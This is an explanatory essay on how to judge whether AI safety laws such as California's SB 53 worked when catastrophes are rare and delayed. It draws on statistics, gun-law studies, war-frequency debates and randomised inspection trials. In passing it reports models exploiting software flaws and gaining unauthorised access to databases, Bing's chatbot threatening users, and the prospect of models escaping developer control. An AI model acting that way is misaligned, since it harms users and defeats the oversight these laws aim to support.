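# Judging whether AI governance interventions worked when harms are rare and delayed

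## What it would mean for an AI rule to have worked

AI governance is the body of laws, treaties, voluntary commitments and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with ordinary, frequent harms such as unfair hiring software. A newer part aims to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping the control of the company that trained it. Evaluating any of these measures, or interventions, means finding out whether less harm followed than would have without it. Evaluators in medicine or road safety can usually count deaths, but those studying AI catastrophes have almost nothing to count, because the harm is rare and may arrive years after the decisions that led to it.

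Suppose a state introduces an AI safety law and a year passes without a catastrophe. Supporters say the law kept people safe, while critics say nothing was going to happen anyway and the law only produced paperwork. A year without a catastrophe is about equally consistent with both claims, so it cannot settle the disagreement. The two sides disagree partly because evidence is missing, but they may also mean different things by "worked".

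### The laws at issue

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, is the oldest of three American state laws on catastrophic AI risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's public archive of AI legislation). The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

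The law covers frontier developers, meaning companies that train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law does not set a limit on how dangerous a model may be. Each large developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks its own framework.

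New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form in March 2026. The last amendments brought it closer to California's law, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but some differences remain in the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new state office before they operate in New York, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. The state's attorney general has since announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

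Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* traces much of the act to the California and New York laws but identifies one new provision, the first state requirement that developers undergo independent third-party audits. The audits are annual and start a year after the law takes effect (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three statutes together as a de facto national standard because the developers they cover operate across the country. This leaves an evaluator with few comparable American developers outside the rules.

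The European Union's AI Act is a much broader law. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and regulates "high-risk" uses more closely. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives exam scoring and CV sorting as examples of high-risk uses. A separate chapter of the law covers general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that high-risk systems need. Legislators amended the act in May 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, partly for that reason.

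| Law | In force by early December 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers' duties, since January 2026 | First yearly state summary of incidents, from January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | None of the developers' duties; registration is open | Developers' duties, January 2027; first yearly state report, from January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nothing | Disclosure and whistleblower duties, January 2027; frameworks and audits, January 2028 |
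| EU AI Act | Eight bans, February 2025; general-purpose model duties, August 2025; most other rules, and enforcement, August 2026; ninth ban, December 2026 | High-risk uses, December 2027; high-risk AI inside regulated products, August 2028 |

So of the three American laws only California's has a record to examine, and that record is eleven months long.

### The missing comparison

Any claim that a rule worked involves a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the rule. Nobody observes the counterfactual, and it is easy to imagine wrongly. The legislature's findings in the text of California's SB 53 acknowledge that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them consistently or in enough detail, so it would be a mistake to assume that no developer would publish one without the law. The *effect* of a rule is the difference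 between what happened and the counterfactual. If five developers publish frameworks under the law and four would have done so anyway, the effect on publication is one framework.

The *base rate* is how often the harm occurs, per year or per unit of use, before the intervention. A catastrophe that happens about once every fifty years has a base rate of about 2% a year. The *lag* is the time between a rule and the harm it should prevent, including the time firms take to respond. An audit duty that begins in 2028 is unlikely to have prevented an accident in 2027 unless firms started preparing early.

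*Confounding* occurs when a third factor affects both who is subject to the rule and how much harm follows. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. These companies probably also train the largest models and employ the most safety staff, so simply comparing them with smaller firms would mix up the law's effects with those of money.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the rule worked than if it did not. If a year without incidents has a probability of 99% under a rule that works and 98% under a rule that does nothing, the ratio is 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. A ratio that close to 1 should barely change anyone's opinion of whether the rule worked.

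### From the statute book to the catastrophe

A law can prevent an AI catastrophe only indirectly, through a series of steps. Companies first have to comply with it. Compliance then has to change how developers behave, such as what they test for, what they refuse to release, and how well they guard their models against theft. Those changes have to make the models themselves safer, for example by making them less likely to help with a pathogen when someone words the request to get around their safeguards. Safer models have to lead to fewer incidents, and some of the incidents prevented have to be ones that would have grown into a catastrophe.

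Evidence is plentiful at the top of this chain because anyone can read a statute, and researchers have begun to grade them. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compared the official AI policies of seven countries and the European Union. They score each portfolio of laws, strategies and guidance as a whole, and tie each score to the provision that supports it. The criteria include whether the portfolio covers serious risks and whether the responsible institutions could carry out its commitments. The researchers note that the scores describe policy on paper and don't estimate outcomes or how well enforcement succeeds. A country could therefore score well even if its policies had no effect.

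Compliance is also fairly easy to check, at least where the duty is to publish, because anyone can see whether a framework exists and whether a transparency report came out with the model. It is harder to tell whether the rule changed a company's conduct. SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework can comply in full and change nothing about what it does. Much of the evidence about conduct is also confidential. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from California's Office of Emergency Services, describes the secure portal through which the office collects incident reports and internal-use risk summaries. The law exempts both from public records requests. Outsiders will see a yearly summary without names, and it will cover a narrow class of events, since most of the incidents the law defines as critical involve death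 or injury.

At the bottom, the evidence runs out. There is no series of AI catastrophes in which to look for a dip.

There are five links between the rule's text and the catastrophe. An evaluator who is 80% sure that each link holds, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 33% sure that all five hold (0.8⁵). Checking only the early links is not enough, because that evidence does little to show whether the weakest link holds, and the weakest is probably near the catastrophe.

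### Three delays, and a moving target

The lag between a rule and its result is really a sum of three delays, and they have different causes.

The first delay is between the rule and a change in conduct. It can last years, as with the European rules for high-risk AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the final text appeared in July 2024, and the last high-risk duties start in August 2028. A company might change its conduct before the deadline to prepare for it, or after the deadline if it doubts that anyone will enforce the rules.

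A change in a developer's conduct also takes time to affect exposure, meaning which models people use. A developer that tightens its testing in March improves the models it releases afterward, but its older models stay in service for a while. Anyone who has downloaded a model with public weights (the numbers that encode what it learned) can keep running that version indefinitely.

The third delay is between exposure and harm. Someone who gets real help with a weapon from a model may still need months or years to build it, and a thief may keep stolen model weights until they become useful. Because of the three delays, an evaluator of the Illinois audits could learn very little from harm data from before about 2029, whatever the data contained.

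Waiting to judge whether an AI rule worked is a problem because conditions change in the meantime. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and eleven others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, reviews the first year after SB 53 passed. In that year, AI made striking advances in mathematics and coding, and risks that had been hypothetical were documented. Models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. SB 53's drafters seem to have expected such changes, because the law requires a state department to review each year whether its definition of a frontier model still fits.

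Drift of this kind can hide a real effect. Suppose a rule halves the risk of catastrophe, which was 2% a year when the rule took effect. During the evaluation period, more capable models raise the risk without the rule to 4%, so the risk with the rule is 2%, the same as before. A before-and-after comparison would find no effect, even though the rule is halving the risk. The comparison can also err in the other direction, by crediting the rule with a fall in risk that occurred because developers made their models safer for commercial reasons.

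### Lowering a risk and averting an event

"The rule worked" can mean that the rule lowered the probability of a catastrophe, or that it prevented a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The first claim can be true when the second is false.

A rule that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 2% a year to 1% has worked in the first sense, because it halved the risk. If a year under the rule passes without a catastrophe, what is the chance that the rule averted one that year?

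Imagine a thousand such years. Without the rule, 20 of them would bring a catastrophe. With the rule, 10 do. If the rule never causes a catastrophe itself, those 10 all belong to the original 20, and the rule has rescued the other 10. That leaves 990 quiet years, of which 10 are rescued ones:

(0.02 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.0101, or about 1%.

In the remaining 99% of quiet years, nothing would have happened even without the rule. If the years are independent, the chance that the rule averted at least one catastrophe over ten quiet years in a row is 1 − (0.98/0.99)^10, or about 9.7%. So even assuming the rule halved the risk, the odds are roughly nine to one that it averted nothing during a decade without disaster.

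The proviso that the rule never causes a catastrophe matters because a badly designed rule might push risky research towards a less careful company. Some of the 10 remaining catastrophes could then be caused by the rule. In the extreme case, it averts all 20 of the original catastrophes and causes 10 new ones. The overall risk still falls from 2% to 1%, but the chance that the rule prevented a catastrophe in a given quiet year doubles, to 20 in 990. So even somebody who knew both risks exactly could place that chance only between about 1% and 2%.

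This partly explains the argument over the quiet year. The critic who says that nothing would have happened anyway is very probably right about that year but may be wrong about the rule. The supporter who says the rule prevented a catastrophe that year is probably wrong, even if the rule is excellent. Nor would a catastrophe under the rule show that it had failed to lower the risk, because an annual risk of 1% still leads to one catastrophe a century on average.

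The decision whether to keep a rule should depend on whether it lowers the risk. If a catastrophe means property damage of more than $1 billion, as in one branch of California's definition, then cutting its annual probability by one percentage point reduces expected losses by more than $10 million a year, even in years when no catastrophe would have happened. Political debate tends to focus on averted events, which are easier to describe than a reduction in risk but almost impossible to identify.

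### Who has to prove what

All this assumes that legislators have already passed a rule. An older debate is about how much evidence they need before passing one. Ziosi et al. (Carnegie) call the problem an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes so fast, governments that act early may entrench policies that do not work, but waiting may leave society open to serious harm.

Many people think the greater danger is regulating without enough evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects their statements and responds to them. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, he insisted that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado,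 an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wants to keep the existing rules until researchers understand what risk AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject any attempt to estimate the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI, because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors take the more moderate position that policies that commit a government heavily should address risks that meet a high standard of evidence.

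The point about calibration is the most awkward one for an evaluator. If nobody can quantify the base rate, nobody can say that a rule cut it from 2% to 1%, as in the example above. That is a fair objection to the precision of such estimates, but it does not show that the risk is low.

Casper and colleagues reply that demanding evidence first favours inaction, because the available evidence is skewed. Companies disclose what suits them. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure and neglect the others. A record without disasters can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before the launch that destroyed it, and those flights helped engineers to discount the warnings. Casper and colleagues also recall that in 1965 a witness urged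 the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence.

Their proposal distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how developers go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label is comparable to process regulation. They concede that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those rules are how governments get evidence. They list fifteen such measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. As of February 2025, they found only one fully in place in the United States, a government AI institute.

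The case against waiting for the first catastrophe looks strong. At a base rate of 2% a year, it would take about 34 years to reach even odds of having seen one, and the proof would arrive with the damage. The claim that process rules cost almost nothing has less support. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration threshold practically negligible and point out that leading developers have already promised many of the same practices, but they don't estimate the cost. If developers were going to follow these practices anyway, the rule would add little burden but perhaps also have little effect. Casper and colleagues respond to the worry that paperwork leads to heavier regulation by saying that it would do so only if the information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy ought to work.

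California's approach follows a similar logic. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out the "trust but verify" principle that shaped SB 53. Under this principle, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check it. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presented the law as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, which generally favours free markets, also endorses mandatory transparency as the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

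An evaluator of a reporting law can ask early on whether the information it produced changed a later decision by a legislator or developer. That question may be answerable within a few years. But it concerns only an early step between the law and any reduction in harm, and a state could collect excellent reports for a decade without making a catastrophe any less likely.

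## What a record of few or no catastrophes can show

The most direct way to judge a rule is to count how often the harm it targets occurs. When the harm is rare, most counts will be zero, so evaluators need to know how much they can infer from a zero.

### Zero events and the rule of three

The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate. If the rate is r a year, the expected number of events in n years is rn, and the probability of none is e^(−rn). At a rate of 0.02 a year, the expected number of catastrophes in a decade is 0.2, and the probability of none is e^(−0.2), or about 82%.

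Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has gone well for every patient so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients has had a given complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the Poisson formula, which gives a probability of e^(−3), or about 0.05, of seeing no events when three are expected.

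By this rule of three, ten years without a catastrophe exclude only rates above about 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. Lowering that limit to 2% a year takes 150 years without a catastrophe. California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and a clean record over that time would leave the limit at more than three catastrophes a year. Counting model releases or users instead of years does not help, because the limit is still three expected events over the period observed.

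The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed an event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical trials, advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The first question matters for AI too, since a developer may not know that someone has stolen its model.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk, not a best guess. Drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make such an effect look more common than it is. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback prefer a Bayesian approach. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what is already known about the risk, and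 updates it on the data. They want the prior to contain real information because priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions when the count is zero. After ten years without a catastrophe, for example, two common neutral priors (the uniform and the Jeffreys) give average estimates of 8.3% and 4.5% a year. The choice of prior alone makes one estimate nearly twice the other, a difference about as large as the effect of the rule in the running example, which halves the risk.

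### What ten quiet years are worth

In that example the rule either cuts the annual risk from 2% to 1% or does nothing. The likelihood ratio for n quiet years is

e^(−0.01n) / e^(−0.02n) = e^(0.01n).

For ten years without a catastrophe, the ratio is 1.1. Someone who began at even odds would end up about 52.5% confident that the rule had halved the risk. Reaching 91% confidence would take a ratio of 10, which requires about 230 years without a catastrophe.

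A catastrophe is much more informative than a quiet year. Catastrophes are half as likely if the rule works, so each one halves the likelihood ratio in favor of the view that it does, and it takes about 69 quiet years to offset one catastrophe.

### How many events a comparison needs

These figures hold only if the evaluator knows the base rate. In practice, the evaluator usually has to estimate it from the years before the rule, and that estimate is noisy too. Researchers commonly aim for 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. To detect a halving of the rate by this standard, a before-and-after comparison over equal periods needs roughly 46 expected events before the rule and 23 after it.

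A Poisson count typically strays from its average by the square root of that average, so the gap between the two counts has a typical error of √(46 + 23), or about 8.3. The expected gap of 23 is about 2.8 times that error, which is the multiple required (1.96 to limit false alarms, plus 0.84 for the power). At 2% a year, 46 catastrophes would be expected over 2,300 years, and the evaluator would then have to watch the rule for another 2,300 years.

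A rule that eliminated the harm would be easier to detect. About eight expected events beforehand would be enough, but at 2% a year that means 400 years before the rule and 400 years after. The method is sound when there are enough events. For a harm that happens once a month, eight months on each side would be enough to detect elimination, and just under four years on each side would be enough to detect a halving.

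### Gun laws: many deaths, little power

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they treat chance as the only source of variation. Schell, Griffin and Morral (2018) tested estimation methods on real data in *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They had many events to analyse, since the United States has roughly 33,000 gun deaths a year.

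The researchers took the actual death rates of the 50 states from 1979 to 2014 and added imaginary laws. In each simulated data set, they picked three, 15 or 35 states at random and gave each a random starting date for the law. The law took full effect either at once or over five years, and it raised deaths, lowered them or did nothing. If it had an effect, they changed the death figures by the equivalent of 1,000 deaths a year if the whole country had the law, or about 3%. They generated 5,000 data sets for each of the 18 combinations. They then ran the statistical models that gun researchers commonly use and checked the models' estimates against the effects they had built in.

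Most models detected the law's effect only about 10% of the time. The best one detected it 50% of the time, and only under the most favourable conditions. Some popular models also falsely detected an effect in at least half of the data sets in which the law had none.

Low power also makes statistically significant findings less reliable. If the true effect is small compared with the noise, only an unusually large estimate can reach significance, so essentially every significant estimate in the simulations exaggerated the effect. With three states and a five-year phase-in, 18% of the best model's significant estimates had the wrong sign, and for other models the share was as high as 37%. With 35 states, the share fell below 1% for the best model.

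Poisson noise cannot explain this. A count of 33,000 typically varies by only about 180 by chance, so a national change of 1,000 would stand out within a year. But death rates also change for many other reasons, which differ by state, and a state's rate in one year closely resembles its rate the year before. Thirty-six years of data therefore contain much less independent information than they seem to. Researchers cannot collect more, because the data already cover all the recorded gun deaths in the country.

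The three-state condition is similar to the situation with frontier AI laws, which only California, New York and Illinois have passed. Schell told Ideastream Public Media (2020) that when very few states have adopted a law, estimates are too imprecise to reveal its effect reliably. The comparison isn't exact, since a good AI law might cut risk by far more than 3%, but evaluators of AI laws don't have a yearly count in the tens of thousands to work with.

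Schell and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which estimate a range of effects consistent with the data instead of classifying a result as significant or not. A later RAND analysis of gun laws used this approach and put the probability that child-access prevention laws are associated with fewer deaths at 97%, according to Ideastream Public Media. Schell attributed this result to the large number of states that had tried the laws. With very few states, the result of a Bayesian analysis mostly reflects the researcher's prior.

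### The long peace

Scholars of war have a similar dispute about an even longer record. The historian John Gaddis used the term "long peace" for the period since 1945, in which the great powers have not fought each other as they did in the two world wars. Possible causes include the spread of democracy, trade, alliances and international organisations. If one of these lowered the risk of a major war, it would be among the most successful interventions in history. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that the decline in war is real.

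The essayist and risk analyst Nassim Taleb thinks the decline in major wars may be an illusion. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) assembled 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. Conflicts with at least 5 million casualties came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied enormously. At that rate, a Poisson process has about a 52% chance of going sixty years without one, so they conclude that the data are not evidence for or against a change. When they rescale casualties to today's world population, which makes ancient wars larger, the average gap shrinks to 35 years and the chance of sixty years without such a war falls to about 18%, which is still unremarkable.

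The computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked how long the peace would have to last before it could be distinguished from chance. His model, described in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), uses 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and counts the deadliest quarter as large. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 onwards, one every 12.8 years. The rate roughly halved, but the 19 earlier wars are far fewer than 46 events.

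*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) simulates histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changes. Each history keeps the real starting dates of the wars and draws their sizes at random from those on record. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The paper estimates that the post-war pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant, and only a few decades less if there were no large wars at all after 2003.

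The 62% counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the simulated history, so it is higher than it would be for a period chosen in advance. Suppose someone had named 1940 in advance as the turning point. If 24 large wars fell at random over those 181 years, five or fewer would land in the last 64 about 10% of the time, which is not far above the usual 5% threshold. Someone evaluating a law can use this kind of test because the law's date is fixed before the results come in.

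Other statisticians do find changes. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, model the whole distribution of battle deaths, not just the largest wars, and identify 1950 as the most likely turning point. That date is uncertain, and *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) lists 1939 and 1965 as other likely candidates. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, also detect shifts, including one in the early to mid-19th century. Clauset does not deny that something may have changed after 1945, but argues that the record limits how big the change could have been.

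In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an essay by Taleb, Pinker says that the long peace is a fact about the past, not a forecast. He also argues that luck is an unlikely explanation, because more changed than the number of wars. Conscription and military spending as a share of GDP fell, territorial conquest almost disappeared, and developed countries stopped planning wars against one another. Pinker concedes that none of this proves war has become less likely, but it is a better argument than the count alone, because luck would give no reason to expect armies to shrink. Evaluators of AI rules can also look at events more frequent than catastrophes, although those have problems of their own.

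Adding up deaths instead of counting wars would make the problem worse. A few enormous wars account for most of the dead, so a long run of small ones is weak evidence of the average death toll per war. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average is at least 1.5 times the recorded average, because the worst possible wars have not happened. Nobody knows whether AI disasters would follow a similar pattern. If they did, a history of minor incidents would make the risk look smaller than it is.

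### Metal detectors and hijackings

Sometimes a simple count does show that a measure worked. The United States introduced metal detectors at its airports in January 1973. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared them with three later measures against terrorism: better security at embassies, tougher laws under President Reagan and the 1986 air strike on Libya. They used interrupted time series analysis, which models the usual variation in the number of attacks and then estimates how much that number shifts once a policy begins. They found that metal detectors were the most successful of the four measures.

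Conditions for evaluating the policy were close to ideal. Hijackings were common, with more than 800 on record before 1986. The policy had a clear starting date, and it could take effect almost immediately because a detector at the gate can stop a gun the day it is switched on.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 and modelled several kinds of attack together, so that a change in one could affect the others. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage-taking in buildings increased as terrorists partly switched methods. Counting only hijackings would therefore overstate the benefit. The benefit of an AI law that covers only the largest developers could be overstated in the same way. If misuse moved to models from smaller companies, incidents involving the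 covered companies' models would fall by more than the total harm.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Some catastrophes can never appear in anyone's records. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people therefore underestimate the risk of disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes when they rely on how often these have happened. The argument has three steps:

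1. A sufficiently severe catastrophe kills all observers, or prevents any from evolving.
2. Anyone who studies the historical record must therefore live in a world where no such catastrophe has occurred.
3. The frequency of catastrophes in the records that observers can study is therefore lower than the true frequency.

If 1,000 planets each had a 20% chance of a giant impact, and 90% of impacts killed all observers, about 200 planets would be hit and 20 of those would still have inhabitants. Adding the 800 planets that escaped gives 820 inhabited planets, of which only 2.4% would have a crater. Scientists who estimated the risk from inhabited planets alone would therefore put it at about an eighth of its true level.

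*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* accepts that people's own past cannot contain a catastrophe that kills everyone, but denies that this biases risk estimates based on the historical record. The disagreement is about how to treat one's own survival. If survival is taken as given, every observer was certain to find a clean record whatever the risk, so the record is not evidence about the risk. If survival is instead treated as something that might not have happened, it is more probable when the risk is low, so a clean record is ordinary evidence of low risk and needs no correction. The second view seems more natural for a law passed last year, because the people evaluating it were alive beforehand and might not have survived.

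Another response is to look for evidence that is not distorted by the fact that only survivors can examine it. In 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark used the Earth's relatively late formation to argue that cosmic disasters able to sterilise the planet happen at most about once in a billion years, but AI has no comparable record.

This dispute makes little difference to someone evaluating AI rules. In the running example, ten years without a catastrophe have a likelihood ratio of 1.1 if survival counts as evidence and 1.0 if it doesn't. The anthropic shadow also applies only to catastrophes that leave no survivors. California's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and an event of that size would leave many witnesses.

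### When the threat never appears

Critics of a rule often cite the absence of harm as proof that the rule was unnecessary. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, makes this argument about the EU AI Act's requirement that providers mark AI-generated content. Lawmakers feared that deepfakes would deceive the public, but according to Masnick this has not become a serious problem, and most altered content has been correctly identified. Meanwhile, the marks expose people who use AI responsibly to accusations of cheating.

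Masnick's argument is stronger for deepfakes than it would be for a rare catastrophe. Deepfakes cost little to make, so if they were as dangerous as lawmakers feared, there should have been many cases by now. If that fear implied even ten major deceptions a year, the probability of a year without any would be less than 1 in 20,000. The marking requirement cannot have caused the quiet period, which came almost entirely before the requirement applied. The argument's weak point is that people don't recognise a successful deepfake, so a count of recognised fakes leaves out the ones that matter most. Masnick also accepts that deepfakes could still become a problem.

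The argument is much weaker for catastrophes, and so is the opposite claim that an absence of catastrophes proves the rule worked. Suppose three hypotheses about a rule in the running example start out equally probable. Under the third, the annual risk was only 0.01% all along.

| Hypothesis | Chance of ten quiet years | Probability after ten quiet years | Probability after a decade with one catastrophe |
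|---|---|---|---|
| The risk was 2% and the rule did nothing | 82% | 30% | 64% |
| The rule cut the risk from 2% to 1% | 90% | 33% | 35% |
| There was almost no risk to begin with | 99.9% | 37% | 0.4% |

A decade without a catastrophe provides little evidence about whether a rule was needed or worked. It slightly favours critics who say the rule was unnecessary over supporters who cite the quiet as proof of success, because quiet is most probable if there was no danger. A single catastrophe would nearly refute the critics. It would also favour sceptics over supporters by almost two to one, where sceptics accept the danger but think the rule did nothing.

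## Randomised experiments with inspections and audits

Random assignment is the standard way to deal with confounding. If a regulator tosses a coin for each of 800 factories to decide whether to inspect it, rich or careful factories are as likely to land in one group as the other, and so are factories that differ in ways nobody recorded. Any later gap in accidents between the groups must come from the inspections or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance tends to produce.

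Legislators seldom randomise who a law applies to. A statute normally binds everyone in a jurisdiction from the same date, and companies would object to one that bound only half of them. Enforcement is easier to randomise, because few agencies have the staff to inspect everyone and some already choose whom to inspect by lottery.

### Inspections at dangerous workplaces

American safety inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident or a complaint. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to have more injuries than others, which makes inspections look useless. Injury rates also usually fall after a bad spell, whether or not an inspector visits, so inspections appear to have caused the fall.

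From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency avoided both problems by picking some workplaces in dangerous industries at random to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The fall lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

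Levine (2012) told Congress why the researchers counted workers' compensation claims rather than the injuries in employers' logs. Employers must keep these logs, but inspectors often find gaps and order better records, so an inspection can raise the recorded number of injuries while the true number falls. In the late 1980s, the federal safety agency fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled. Compensation claims avoid this problem because an inspection gives nobody a new reason to record them. Anyone who counts AI incidents before and after an audit will face the same problem as with the injury logs.

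The study is not quite a randomised experiment. The US Department of Labor notes in its review that the researchers did not have the list from which the agency randomly selected workplaces to inspect. They could not identify the workplaces that were on the list but not selected, so they compared the inspected workplaces with uninspected ones in the same industry and region. The department rates the causal evidence as "moderate".

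The same researchers later studied a true lottery, in a federal programme that covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the work, estimates that being drawn reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. For the 80% of drawn workplaces that inspectors visited, the estimate is 4%. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if inspections had no effect, was 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

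Inspectors also visited about 24% of the workplaces that were not chosen in the lottery, which shrinks the measured difference. Dividing the 3% by the gap between 80% and 24% roughly corrects for this and gives about 5%. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, report a larger effect from the same programme, 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. The longer period and a different estimation method may explain the remaining difference. The estimates all point to fewer injuries, but the size of the effect is still uncertain, even with a lottery among 13,000 workplaces.

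### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly pollution audits of its dirtier plants since 1996. Each plant hires and pays a private auditor. Before the experiment described here, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

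In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tried another arrangement on a random half of 473 plants. They randomly assigned each treated plant an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, accurate auditors earned more than inaccurate ones.

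Among plants under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance with the pollution standard, and many of the false figures were just below the limit. The new arrangement cut such false readings by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the treated plants, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that pollution at the treated plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

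Every treated plant got the whole package, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of assigning auditors at random from that of paying them centrally or repeating their readings. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, for instance, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

### Twice the inspections, little less pollution

Over the same period, the team ran a second experiment with the same regulator, on the state's own inspections. According to a project summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants received extra inspections. Each of the 481 had one guaranteed visit in the first quarter and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. This more than doubled the number of inspections, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value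 of Regulatory Discretion* that compliance rose only slightly.

The researchers attribute the small effect of the extra inspections to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to pollute most up to ten times a year. The extra inspections were assigned at random and found fewer extreme violators. In the researchers' simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The threefold figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that extra inspections did little.

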